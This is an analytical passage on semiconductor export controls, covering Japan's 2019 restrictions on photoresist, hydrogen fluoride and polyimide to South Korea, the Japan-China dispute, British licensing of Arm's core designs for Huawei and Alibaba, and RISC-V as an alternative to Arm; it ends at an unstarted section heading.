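On 1 July 2019 Japan announced stricter licensing for three materials exported to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a tough plastic film for flexible displays). From 4 July, exporters needed a separate licence for each contract instead of one bulk licence for many shipments, and had to tell the trade ministry who would use the material and for what. Officials could now delay or refuse any individual sale, though Japan didn't ban the exports.

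In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. When Japan announced the controls, the government's chief spokesman, Yoshihide Suga, complained that South Korea had not found a satisfactory solution before a G20 summit, but denied that Japan was retaliating. He said that the mutual trust behind the export system had eroded, the South China Morning Post reported.

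The trade ministry gave reasons unrelated to the court: "inappropriate incidents" had occurred, Korean customers often placed orders at short notice, and a major supplier had a duty to control its exports properly. It refused to describe the incidents, according to a summary of its statements by CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls. The security concern had some basis, since hydrogen fluoride can also be used to make chemical weapons. But Suga had linked the controls to the labour dispute, and most outsiders saw them as retaliation.

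Japan officially justified the controls on security grounds, which made them easier to defend under trade law but harder to use in a negotiation. It could not openly offer to restore supplies in return for a settlement of the labour cases without admitting that security was a pretext. South Korea had no clear demand to accept, and its government could more easily present the dispute at home as an attack than as a deal worth considering.

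### What happened to the three chemicals

South Korea looked extremely vulnerable because it bought 94% of its fluorinated polyimide, 92% of its photoresist and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan in the first five months of 2019, according to CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea* (2019). Its dependence on Japanese polyimide looks much smaller in official trade data, whose categories are broader than the products chipmakers need. Japan supplied only 21% of South Korea's imports in the relevant category in 2018, according to Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024).

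Makioka and Zhang's study is the most detailed measurement of the controls' effects. They compared Japan's exports of each chemical to South Korea with its exports of the same chemical to other countries and of related products to South Korea. They assumed that these exports would have moved in parallel without the new rules. They then repeated the calculation 1,000 times as if Japan had restricted some other product or destination, to see how often a change as large would appear by chance.

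| Chemical | Reach of the stricter licensing | Japanese exports to South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Broad, with strict checks because of its link to chemical weapons | Fell by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019 |
| Photoresist | EUV grades and a few others, under 1% of the trade category by quantity | No clear fall |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Only part of the trade category | No clear change |

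#### Hydrogen fluoride

Makioka and Zhang's logarithmic estimate for the third quarter was −3.44, which means Japanese exports were about 3% of what they would otherwise have been (e<sup>−3.44</sup> ≈ 0.032). Japan shipped 479 tonnes to South Korea in July, 83.7% less than in June, according to official statistics reported by The Japan Times (2019). Japan did not approve any exports of liquid hydrogen fluoride until mid-November, more than four months after the announcement, according to Haggard and Kim.

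The effect lasted. An earlier version of the study, Makioka and Zhang (2023), estimated that the fall averaged 87.9% from July 2019 to May 2021. Both estimates may be somewhat too high because they use exports to other countries as the baseline, and Japanese companies sent more hydrogen fluoride to those countries. Exports to the United States, for instance, rose by 94.6%. Correcting for this would still leave a large fall.

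South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed, however. The country bought more from Taiwan and the United States, and some of the American supply may have been Japanese hydrogen fluoride shipped through the United States. China was already South Korea's largest supplier, with 63% of imports in 2018.

#### Photoresist

Japan's photoresist controls covered the kind for EUV machines and exempted nearly all the photoresist that South Korean factories used in mass production, so they were far narrower than headlines suggested. South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan jumped in July as companies rushed to buy, dipped for a few months and then recovered. Japan approved the first photoresist exports under the new system in August. In December it began to allow three-year bulk licences for some photoresist exports but kept the stricter rules for the other two chemicals (Shilov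 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).

Even so, Samsung found another source. South Korea's imports of photoresist from Belgium rose by an estimated 947.5% in the third quarter of 2019, from only about $3.9 million in all of 2018. A few expensive shipments can explain most of the rise, because EUV photoresist costs $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, whereas the Belgian photoresist South Korea bought in 2018 averaged about $5.50.

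The Belgian supplier was RMQC, a joint venture between IMEC and JSR, so Samsung had replaced photoresist from Japan with photoresist from a partly Japanese company. JSR kept its customer, and Japan's licensing system did not prevent the sale. A factory abroad can weaken a government's control over a chokepoint as much as foreign ownership can.

#### Fluorinated polyimide

Makioka and Zhang found no visible change in trade in polyimide, but their data could not separate the restricted grades from the rest and could have hidden a sharp fall in a small, specialised trade. The same is true of EUV photoresist. Their results therefore show only that any damage from Japan's controls on these two chemicals was too small to visibly affect the much larger trade categories that include them, not that the controls were harmless.

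### Chip output and South Korea's response

South Korea exported fewer chips in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory chips had slumped worldwide, and Makioka and Zhang called their evidence of harm inconclusive. They also found that imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by an estimated 98.6% in the third quarter. They suggested that Korean companies had put off buying machines because they might not have the chemicals to run them. The slump seems at least as good an explanation, since memory makers usually cut investment when prices fall. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Makioka and Zhang put the fall at 54.7% in a summary of the earlier version of their paper.

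The effect on investment is clearer. In August 2019 the South Korean government announced that it would spend 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years to produce 100 strategic products at home, including the three chemicals. A year later it extended the list to 338. By January 2020 a Korean company, Soulbrain, could mass-produce liquid hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking, and Samsung later used Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production.

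Four leading Korean materials companies sold 38.7% more in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018. Japanese companies also expanded their factories in South Korea, and four of their subsidiaries there increased sales by 55.7% over the same period. The Japanese parent companies' own sales fell each year, including by 10.3% in 2021. Makioka and Zhang described these figures as only suggestive, because the sample was small and sales in South Korea had been rising before the dispute.

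*Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that listed South Korean companies capable of making the restricted materials built more production capacity and sold more, but did not increase their research spending. Research funding therefore does not seem to have been the main reason that South Korea adapted. The findings suggest that these companies already knew most of what they needed to know, but had lacked customers willing to switch from Japanese suppliers until Japan's controls gave buyers a reason to.

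In January 2020, Morita Chemical shipped high-purity hydrogen fluoride to South Korea for the first time in six months. By then, the Japanese government was trying to save a market that its export restrictions had endangered. In *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*, Kwon linked the export approval to the risk that Korean production posed to Japanese companies.

The controls remained until March 2023, according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan*, an entry in a database of trade measures. Earlier that month, South Korea's new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had offered to compensate the forced labourers through a Korean foundation, so that the Japanese companies would not have to pay. Japan got much of what it had wanted, but only after nearly four years, and Yoon had come to office wanting better relations with Japan for reasons of security as well as trade. The controls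 probably did not bring about the concession, since the previous president had refused it when the shortage was at its worst.

Japan's export controls on South Korea were a weak test of photoresist as a weapon, although they are often cited as proof that materials make a poor one. Japan cut off the chemical that South Korea could most easily replace and soon relaxed its controls on photoresist, which South Korea could not easily replace. The effect of withholding ordinary photoresist from a country's factories for six months remains untested.

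### Controls on equipment for China

Japan's next major use of export licensing followed American policy and was aimed mainly at China, although the rules did not name it. From 23 July 2023, exporters needed individual licences to send 23 kinds of chipmaking and inspection equipment to about 160 countries. *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, found that exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose after the announcement and again after the rules took effect. This does not show that the controls failed, because they covered a narrow range of advanced machines, which trade statistics mix with many unrestricted ones. But it does show that Japan still had a lot of business to lose in China, which together with Hong Kong bought $5.8 billion of this equipment in 2022, or 30% of Japan's exports of it. Japan had announced still tighter controls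 by early 2025, according to Asia Economy's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*, and the MATCH Act would press it to go further.

### The dispute with China since November 2025

In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to deploy its armed forces if it threatened Japan's survival. China demanded that she retract the remark, and advised its citizens not to travel to Japan. It then turned to trade:

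- In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes. By one estimate the ban could affect 40% of Chinese exports to Japan, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint. The Wall Street Journal reported that China had also begun to restrict rare earths, a group of metals essential for powerful magnets, and the magnets themselves.
- In June it banned all dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).
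- In September it made importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit thin films on wafers, pay deposits of up to 99.2%. China said that Japanese companies were selling the gas too cheaply and called the measure provisional, as ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reported.

China's duties on Japanese dichlorosilane affect little trade. China imported only $2.6 million of the gas from Japan in July 2026, about a third of its total imports of the gas, and South Korea had overtaken Japan as its main supplier the year before, according to The Straits Times' *China hits Japan with anti-dumping measures on chip chemical* (2026). Shin-Etsu told AFP that it expected no material effect on its business, according to The Standard's *China starts charging fees on chipmaking chemical from Japan*. China put duties on a Japanese chip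 material it could largely do without, and not on photoresist, where duties would have hurt its own factories.

Late in 2025 several Asian outlets reported that Japan was preparing to restrict photoresist exports to China, or had already begun. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara replied that, as far as he knew, Japan had made no such change to its export controls. In July 2026 The Epoch Times' *中國晶片陷危機 日本斷供光阻劑重創中共* (2026) revived the rumour, relaying unconfirmed market talk of a complete cut-off. That story is hard to reconcile with Japan's public conduct. In September Kihara was still promising to study China's antidumping duties on dichlorosilane and "respond appropriately", according to *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*, a Jiji Press report.

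Takaichi and President Xi Jinping shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 but held no formal talks. She said there that Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed since 1972, according to The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026). Ganglani's *Why Xi's brief APEC handshake with Takaichi reflects a frozen China-Japan relationship* (2026) described the handshake as the closest thing to a thaw in a year. China has a strong chokepoint of its own in rare earths, but after a year of pressure it had not obtained the retraction it demanded.

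### Whether Japan's restraint is a sign of weakness

One view is that Japan has not used photoresist as leverage because it is too vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. Its carmakers need Chinese materials for electric vehicles, and Takaichi has avoided any response that might lead China to cut off the supply. She also can't count on the United States to intervene. Ryo Sahashi, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told Bloomberg that Japan could no longer deal with China through Washington, because relations between China and the United States were fairly good.

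Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics doubts that the threat is significant. China has little demand for the best photoresists because it can't import the machines that use them. "Whatever could be choked off has already been choked off," she told Bloomberg. She thinks Japanese companies selling less advanced equipment to China could suffer in a serious round of retaliation.

Zhang is right about EUV photoresist, but her argument does not work for ArF photoresist. Chinese chipmakers use ArF photoresist to make everything from fairly ordinary processors to Huawei's AI chips, and they have almost no domestic supply. Bloomberg Economics thought that Japanese curbs on advanced photoresist could cripple China's chip ambitions and that finding alternatives could take years. The main argument against an embargo, as Japan learned from South Korea, is that it would give every Chinese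 factory a reason to test Chinese photoresist. Japanese companies might never recover a market worth about 12.3 billion yuan (roughly $1.7 billion).

The other view is that the threat works because Japan has not carried it out. Both governments know what Japan could do, and China has been careful about how far it goes. Its January ban was vague enough to enforce loosely, and Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China called it "a further warning shot, not a death blow". If Beijing did not fear retaliation, it could have done much more damage by stopping all rare-earth exports to Japan.

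China may have held back for other reasons. It sells a great deal to Japan, and a full rare-earth embargo would have pushed more countries to look for other suppliers. Officials in Beijing have not explained their choices, so outsiders cannot tell how much photoresist influenced them. The pattern still fits deterrence better than simple weakness, since China has aimed its chip measures at a gas that it can buy from South Korea. The threat of losing Japanese photoresist may stop China from going further, but it has not made China withdraw any measures.

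### The state-backed purchase of JSR

While tightening its equipment controls, Japan also acted to secure ownership of its photoresist industry. In 2023 the Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund that the industry ministry oversees, agreed to buy JSR, and it delisted the company in 2024. The deal was worth about ¥900 billion, according to Envisioning's *EUV Photoresist Materials*.

JSR and the fund presented the purchase as a way to invest for the long term and bring together Japan's materials companies. Murashige, writing a few months after the announcement, also recommended closer coordination among Japanese photoresist makers and thought they might need government support. But a fund with purely commercial aims would not have needed state backing. The government chose to put a supplier of a critical material under domestic control before a foreign buyer could make an offer,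 whereas Britain had let a Japanese group buy Arm.

State ownership of JSR adds little to Japan's legal power over photoresist made in Japan, which already needed an export licence in 2019, when JSR was still publicly traded. It could matter more for JSR's operations abroad. Through the fund, the government now has influence over JSR, the Japanese partner in the Belgian venture that supplied Samsung, and over Inpria in the United States. It would still have to take account of Belgian and American law, and of IMEC, a partner in the Belgian venture.

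The purchase also makes an embargo more expensive for the government. If Japan stopped selling photoresist to China, the state-backed fund would bear part of the loss as JSR's owner.

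## Export controls on Arm's designs: Huawei in 2019 and Alibaba in 2022

Arm has twice withheld technology from a large Chinese customer because of export controls. In May 2019 it suspended work with Huawei, the phone and telecoms company, and in 2022 it decided not to offer its fastest server cores to Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business. There is no sign that the British government ordered either step. American law was the reason for the first and much of the reason for the second, and both times Arm itself worked out what the law required.

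### How British law reaches a chip design

The Export Control Act 2002 gives British ministers the power to restrict exports. They used it to make the Export Control Order 2008, which sets out the kinds of control and the basis for licensing and enforcement. The main list of dual-use items is in the Dual-Use Regulation, which Britain kept when it left the EU. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the government's combined list of controlled items is almost 400 pages long.

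The list covers technology as well as goods, and technology includes models, diagrams, formulae and instructions. Emailing any of these abroad counts as an export, as does making them available online or describing them on a video call in enough detail to have the same effect. If an Arm engineer in Cambridge gives a customer in Shanghai access to a listed design, Arm has exported it.

For each design, the process has four steps:

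1. Arm compares the design with the technical descriptions on the list. If it matches none of them, Arm can usually send it without a licence, unless the government has concerns about the customer or the intended use.
2. If the design is on the list, Arm checks the destination. An open general licence, which any exporter can register to use, covers most dual-use items going to the EU, the United States, Japan and a few other countries. In June 2026 the government added South Korea and Singapore, according to National Law Review's *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026). China is not among them, so Arm would normally need a licence for a particular customer and item.
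3. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), a government licensing office, assesses the application against published criteria and grants or refuses the licence.
4. ECJU audits exporters, and the tax and customs authority, HMRC, investigates breaches. Exporting a listed item without a licence is a crime with a maximum sentence of 10 years, though HMRC settles most cases for a payment.

The first step depends on the exporter's own judgement, and the government has few people to check it. ECJU had five trained compliance inspectors for the whole country in January 2023 and was recruiting three more, according to the UK Government's *Developments in UK Strategic Export Controls* (2023). Files also leave no trace at a border. As a large public company with many American customers, Arm has strong reasons to comply, but a smaller firm that chose not to would be hard to catch.

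A design firm can lose sales to slow licensing even when ECJU approves its exports. Simon Beresford-Wylie, then chief executive of Imagination Technologies, a British company that licenses graphics and processor designs, described this problem to MPs in the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022). He thought the British rules were good and narrowly focused, but said ECJU took so long that Imagination had lost "quite a number of sales" to competitors in North America, China and even Britain. Licensing was still slow in 2025, and the UK Government conceded in its report on that year that it had missed its published targets.

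### How fast a processor core has to be

The entry most relevant to Arm is 3E002 in the UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025). It covers technology for developing or producing processor cores that work on at least 32 bits at a time and exceed any of three performance limits, one of which is four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle. Floating-point numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation, and scientists use the 64-bit kind to simulate things like weather, aircraft and nuclear explosions.

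Suppose a core has two 128-bit vector units, which are circuits that do the same calculation on several numbers at once. Each unit holds two 64-bit numbers, so the core produces 2 × 2 = 4 results per cycle and stays within the limit. If each unit is widened to 256 bits, the core produces 2 × 4 = 8 results per cycle, and its design needs a licence.

Arm's two main families of server cores differ in a similar way. The Neoverse N2 has two 128-bit vector units, and the Neoverse V1 has two 256-bit ones. This limit is therefore the most likely reason the V series needs a licence, although Arm has not named the entry. The calculation counts a combined multiplication and addition as one result. Counting it as two would also put the N2 over the limit.

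Finished chips and computers have separate limits. The limit for chips is a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so a chip reaches the limit with 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The government's list also gives 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers as an example, but that comes to only 4,800, and the correct figure is 375 trillion. The drafters may have copied an example from the American rules, where the main limit is 4,800.

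For computers the measure is adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>

R is each processor's speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for old-style supercomputer processors with very long vectors and 0.3 for all others. The limit is 70.

The table applies all three limits to an imaginary server processor with 128 cores running at 3 GHz. Each core produces eight 64-bit results per cycle, which count as 16 operations because APP counts multiplication and addition separately. Each core performs 256 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers.

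| What crosses the border | British limit | Imaginary processor | Licence needed under this limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the core | 4 results per cycle | 8 | Yes |
| Finished chip | TPP of 6,000 | 128 × 3 billion × 256 = 98 trillion operations; × 8 bits = 786 | No |
| Computer with one such chip | APP of 70 | 128 × 3 billion × 16 = 6.1 trillion operations; × 0.3 = 1.8 | No |

A computer would need 38 of these chips sharing memory to exceed the APP limit. British law can therefore require a licence for the design of a core but not for a chip containing 128 of those cores. This is partly reasonable, because a customer with the design, rather than just a chip, can make as many chips as it likes and modify them. But the difference in treatment matters a great deal now that Arm sells both designs and chips.

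### Huawei

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List of foreign organisations, which meant that companies needed a licence to supply Huawei with items covered by American export law. Within a week the BBC reported that Arm had told its staff to suspend contracts, technical support and negotiations with Huawei because Arm's designs contained US-origin technology. All the processors Huawei designed for its phones and servers were Arm-based, so many commentators expected the suspension to cripple its chip business.

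Arm's suspension of business with Huawei lasted about five months. In October 2019 Arm told Reuters that it had reviewed its current architecture, version 8, and the next one, and had concluded that both were of British origin. It could therefore support HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary. Arm had found too little American technology in the two architectures for American controls to apply under the de minimis rule, so it did not need Washington to change the rules.

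Huawei was also better protected than most Arm customers because it held a licence for version 8 of Arm's architecture, which it described as permanent. A company with only a core licence would have had to keep using old cores while its competitors moved to new ones, but Huawei could keep designing better cores itself as long as it had good engineers. It had already designed the Taishan cores in its Kunpeng server processors.

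Manufacturing was a much bigger problem. In 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2020 Huawei launched the Kirin 9000 phone processor, which TSMC had made before the cutoff. Huawei had no new high-end phone processor until August 2023, when it launched the Kirin 9000S. SMIC manufactured that chip in China, and it combined Taishan cores with smaller cores.

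The processor still ran the Arm instruction set, so Huawei had not needed to replace Arm to recover. Losing its foundry did Huawei far more damage than Arm's suspension of support. That comparison somewhat understates the leverage of chip design, because Arm resumed support after a few months and a permanent refusal to license later architectures would have taken much longer to do harm.

### Alibaba and the Neoverse V series

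In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba could not buy Arm's Neoverse V designs. Arm had concluded that the United States and Britain would not license the exports because the cores were too fast, according to Silicon UK's *ARM Refuses To Sell Advanced Chip Designs To Alibaba*, which relayed the report. It was the first known case of Arm deciding it could not export its most advanced designs to China.

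Arm could have applied for the licences anyway, but it had little reason to expect success, since two months earlier the United States had announced a presumption of refusal for technology related to advanced chips. Arm's decision is good evidence that it takes the controls seriously, but because Arm did not apply, nobody outside government knows whether Britain would have objected on its own.

The case for applying American law to the V series was strong, because Arm reportedly developed the cores in the United States and Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* described them as American technology. The same article connected the refusal to an American rule against helping China build supercomputers above 100 petaflops, or 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet. But that rule covers complete machines,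 and Arm could hardly know how large a computer a customer would eventually build.

Arm confirmed the main point of the newspaper report in later filings. In its annual report for the year to March 2025, it told investors that the V series exceeded both countries' performance limits and needed a licence from each before delivery to customers in China. Such licences were hard to get, and neither government had a set deadline for answering. Customers wanted certainty, so Arm had been offering them cores below the limits, which shows that export controls can divert sales even when no licence is refused.

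Alibaba still had a good processor built with these other cores. In 2021, before the refusal became public, its chip unit T-Head had introduced the Yitian 710, a server processor with 128 cores based on Arm's then-new version 9 architecture. Alibaba did not name the core, and Tom's Hardware guessed that it came from the Neoverse N series. The chip set a record on a standard test of integer arithmetic, which takes up much of a cloud server's time. The test's organisers later removed the result because customers could not buy the chip.

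The limit in 3E002 applies to floating-point results per core, so a designer can stay below it and still build a chip with many cores that is fast at other work. Alibaba was still at a disadvantage, since Amazon was already using V-series cores in its own cloud processors. A T-Head engineer told the Financial Times, "They won't sell good products to us even if we have money." Alibaba also had its own RISC-V cores to develop.

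Arm lost very little from the controls. It reported that its inability to sell its fastest cores in China had not materially affected its business, and its Chinese revenue grew by 7% in the year to March 2025. China's share of Arm's revenue fell from 25% to 19% over two years, mainly because Arm grew faster elsewhere. A broader ban would cost Arm much more. It would also be hard to limit to particular customers once the designs had been delivered, because nearly all of Arm's Chinese business goes through Arm China, a separate company that sublicenses the designs and that Arm doesn't control. The British and American governments therefore have the best chance of stopping a design before it reaches Arm China.

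### Why American law usually decides

British export controls apply to designs exported from Britain, whereas American controls still apply to American technology after it leaves the United States. Britain might therefore have little say over a core that Arm developed in Texas and sent to China from there, but the United States would have a say over a core from Cambridge if it contained enough American technology.

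British executives' evidence to MPs in July 2022 suggests that American controls mattered more in practice than British ones. Paul Williamson, a senior vice-president at Arm, said that controls on China had increased and often depended on what percentage of a design came from a particular country. American controls had stopped Arm from supplying certain named organisations, but he had not found the British government pushing for tighter limits on Arm's technology. Andrew Rickman, chief executive of the optical-chip maker Rockley Photonics, said that British controls had not affected his company, but that it had to stop working with a Chinese partner when the United States put that partner on the Entity List.

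They were speaking before the American controls of October 2022 and Britain's own limits on AI chips, so Arm may see the balance differently now. But the difference in legal reach remains. Arm's finding that its architectures are British protects its sales to a company like Huawei only while the United States exempts designs with only a small share of American content. Washington removed that exemption for some of ASML's machines in 2023 and could do the same for processor designs.

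Britain could try to strengthen its position by persuading Arm to develop more of its cores in Cambridge, but strict British export controls would discourage this. As the briefing on Mondaq points out, companies consider export controls when they choose where to put research teams, and have little reason to develop technology in a country that will not let them export it. Arm already has American engineers who could do the work. Each time Britain refused an export that the United States would have allowed, Arm would have a reason to move its next design beyond British control.

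### British rules since 2024

The limit on processor cores comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, so its other members have agreed to the same test. Britain added its first limits on AI chips separately. Wassenaar members decide by consensus, and Russia reportedly blocked new controls on emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. Britain, the EU and other governments have therefore been adding items through their own laws.

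The UK Government's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force from 1 April that year, required exporters to have a licence to send a chip to any country if it had a TPP of at least 6,000 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The regulations give the example of a chip with two processing units, each capable of 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which has a TPP of 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400. They also covered the technology for developing such chips, so a British firm could not avoid the rule by exporting an AI processor's design instead of the processor.

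The government amended the list again in May 2025 to bring British law into line with international agreements, according to Strong (2025), in *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025*. Flaherty, in *Farewell Cortex as ARM looks to product rebranding and China risks*, instead wrote that the amendment had matched American controls on high-performance cores. Arm had expected to need British licences for the V series as early as 2022, so the amendment cannot have first brought those cores under British control.

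A larger change took effect on 16 December 2025. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) announced that the government would move its national controls on emerging technologies into a new "500 series" within the main dual-use list. This brought Great Britain into line with Northern Ireland, where EU controls apply directly. The new entry for AI chips kept the TPP limit of 6,000 but dropped the condition about data transfer. Under the old wording, a designer could have avoided the control by slowing a chip's connections without reducing its processing speed.

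Another entry in the 500 series could affect Arm more as foundries adopt gate-all-around transistors for their most advanced chips. It covers technology for developing or producing chips with these transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel. A core that Arm supplies as a general description, for the customer to adapt to any factory, would probably fall outside the entry, but a layout that Arm had prepared for a gate-all-around process might be covered, whatever the core's speed.

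The next amendments were due on 1 December 2026. In October, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced in *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) that the amendments would update controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, according to an updated version of the notice on the compliance blog Mr. Sanctions (*Notice to Exporters 2026/24*, 2026). The start date still depended on parliamentary procedure, and neither version gives the new performance limits.

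The EU's update of 20 November is a reasonable guide to what Britain might adopt, because the two lists matched closely in 2025. It extends controls to data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip made with advanced transistors. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 needs a licence if those parts cover 500 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6, but not if they cover 600, which gives a density of 5. The 128-core processor in the table has a TPP of 786, well below even the new limit.

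### Whether anyone can set a limit for ordinary processors

Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, doubts that governments could restrict general-purpose processors for AI the way they restrict Nvidia's graphics processors. "They would have to limit everything," he told Reuters in June 2026, in an interview carried by The Standard. He called a ban nearly impossible because limits on performance and memory bandwidth would be so hard to choose. General-purpose processors are everywhere, and the ones AI companies buy are much like the rest.

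Haas had a commercial interest in the answer. On the same day, Arm named ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a customer for its own finished chip, the AGI CPU. Arm expects the chip to bring in $15 billion a year in about five years, roughly three times Arm's total revenue in the year to March 2026. Arm has said that several of the chip's new customers are in China.

His claim is too strong when applied to processors in general. Governments have already set a performance limit for processor cores, and Arm applies it when deciding what to license in China. A limit on finished processors would be no harder to specify.

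Choosing a useful limit would be much harder. TPP works fairly well for graphics processors because training and running AI models consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which is what TPP measures. Demand for ordinary processors has grown because of AI agents, which browse the internet and run other software between calls to the model. That work depends on how many programs a processor can run at once and how quickly it can fetch data, so a chip with a low TPP can still do it very well. A limit low enough to block such chips would also block a large share of the servers that banks, shops and websites buy.

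Regulators can avoid some of this by asking where a chip will be used. The EU applies its new lower limit only to chips for data centres, so a similar rule for processors would exempt laptops and phones. It would still cover every ordinary cloud server, and officials would have to decide which ones were for AI. A data centre can also change what its processors do in a few minutes, even long after officials have checked the licence application.

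The United States took another approach on 19 November 2026, five months after Haas spoke. It already presumed that logic chips from the most advanced factories fell under its AI controls, and a new rule made that presumption harder for foundries to overcome, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Manufacturers therefore take on some of the regulator's work of telling chips apart. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total, equivalent to 2,000 chips at the British limit.

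The same rule may help Arm sell finished chips. Foundries need a licence to supply certain advanced chips if the company that designed them is neither approved nor authorised by the American government. Firms based outside Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries cannot become authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore find it easier to buy a processor from Arm than to have its own design made, as long as the finished chip was not itself subject to export controls.

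Britain would have less say over these sales than over Arm's licences. TSMC makes chips for Arm in Taiwan, and a processor shipped directly from there to a Chinese data centre is not exported from Britain, so ordinary British export controls would probably not apply. The British government's best opportunity to intervene would come earlier, when Arm sends the design to the foundry. The open general licence does not list Taiwan as a destination, so Arm might need an individual licence to send a core above the 3E002 limit there. Refusing that licence would stop production for all of Arm's customers, including the American ones.

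## RISC-V as a substitute for Arm

A company that lost access to Arm's designs would most likely turn to RISC-V, because Intel and AMD rarely license x86 to anyone else. RISC-V is already common in small controllers, where the chipmaker often writes all the software. It has hardly begun to replace Arm in phones, and Chinese companies are only now releasing RISC-V processors for general-purpose servers.

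### Origin and governance

Krste Asanović and two students at the University of California, Berkeley, started RISC-V in 2010 because they wanted an instruction set without proprietary restrictions. They published the first manual in May 2011. According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026), other universities showed little interest at first because they preferred to teach what industry used. Companies were more interested, and 40 of them came to the first workshop in January 2015. A foundation took charge of the standard that year. Its successor, RISC-V International, is a Swiss association whose members develop and ratify additions to the standard.

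All RISC-V processors share a small base set of instructions. Designers can add standard extensions, for example for vector arithmetic, or invent their own. This makes it cheap to tailor a chip to one job, but processors can become so different that software for one no longer runs on another. In late 2024, members of RISC-V International ratified RVA23, a common set of features for processors that run operating systems such as Linux, so that programmers have one target.

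### What a company has to replace

| What Arm's customers use | What RISC-V offers free | What the company must still build or buy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The whole specification | Nothing, unless it wants its own extensions |
| Processor core | A few open-source designs | A competitive core and the tests to prove that it works |
| Compilers and operating systems | Standard open-source compilers and Linux | Tuning for its core and drivers for its hardware |
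| Applications | Open-source programs that others have adapted | Its own programs, and those of any supplier it can persuade |
| Engineers | Public manuals and university courses | People who have already built and programmed such chips |

Libnanews' *RISC-V* notes that the instruction set is free, but a core that uses it can be proprietary. The core is usually the most expensive item for a chip designer. Engineers have to check that it carries out every combination of instructions correctly, because a mistake they find after manufacture can mean making the chip again. RISC-V International says this burden led many companies to license cores that specialists had already tested. SiFive, which RISC-V's inventors founded to make custom chips, became a licensing business. A company that leaves Arm may therefore end up paying another licensor.

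Software is harder to budget for because much of it belongs to other people. If a company has a program's source code, a compiler can translate most of it for RISC-V. Programmers have to rewrite any parts that use Arm instructions directly, which are common in video and encryption software, and retest the whole program. If only an outside supplier has the source code, the company must wait for that supplier to release a RISC-V version. Until then, the company's processor can translate the Arm version as it runs, but the program will be slower.

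Switching to a new instruction set can take weeks or years. Rumble Technologies moved a camera from MIPS, an older instruction set, to RISC-V in three weeks, but the camera used a reprogrammable chip, so the company didn't need to have a new one manufactured. Nvidia announced in 2016 that it would switch the small control processors inside its graphics chips to RISC-V, and it shipped a billion of the new cores in 2024. Apple took about three years, from 2020 to 2023, to move its Mac computers from x86 to Arm. It controlled the chips, the operating system and the main programming tools, and it had used Arm in its phones for over a decade. A phone maker that depends on Google's Android and many outside software companies would probably need longer.

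In its *Form 20-F* (2025), the annual filing with the American securities regulator, Arm called the development of alternative architectures "a time-intensive process" and said that customers would probably face significant costs if they switched, but it gave investors no estimate.

### Adoption by market segment

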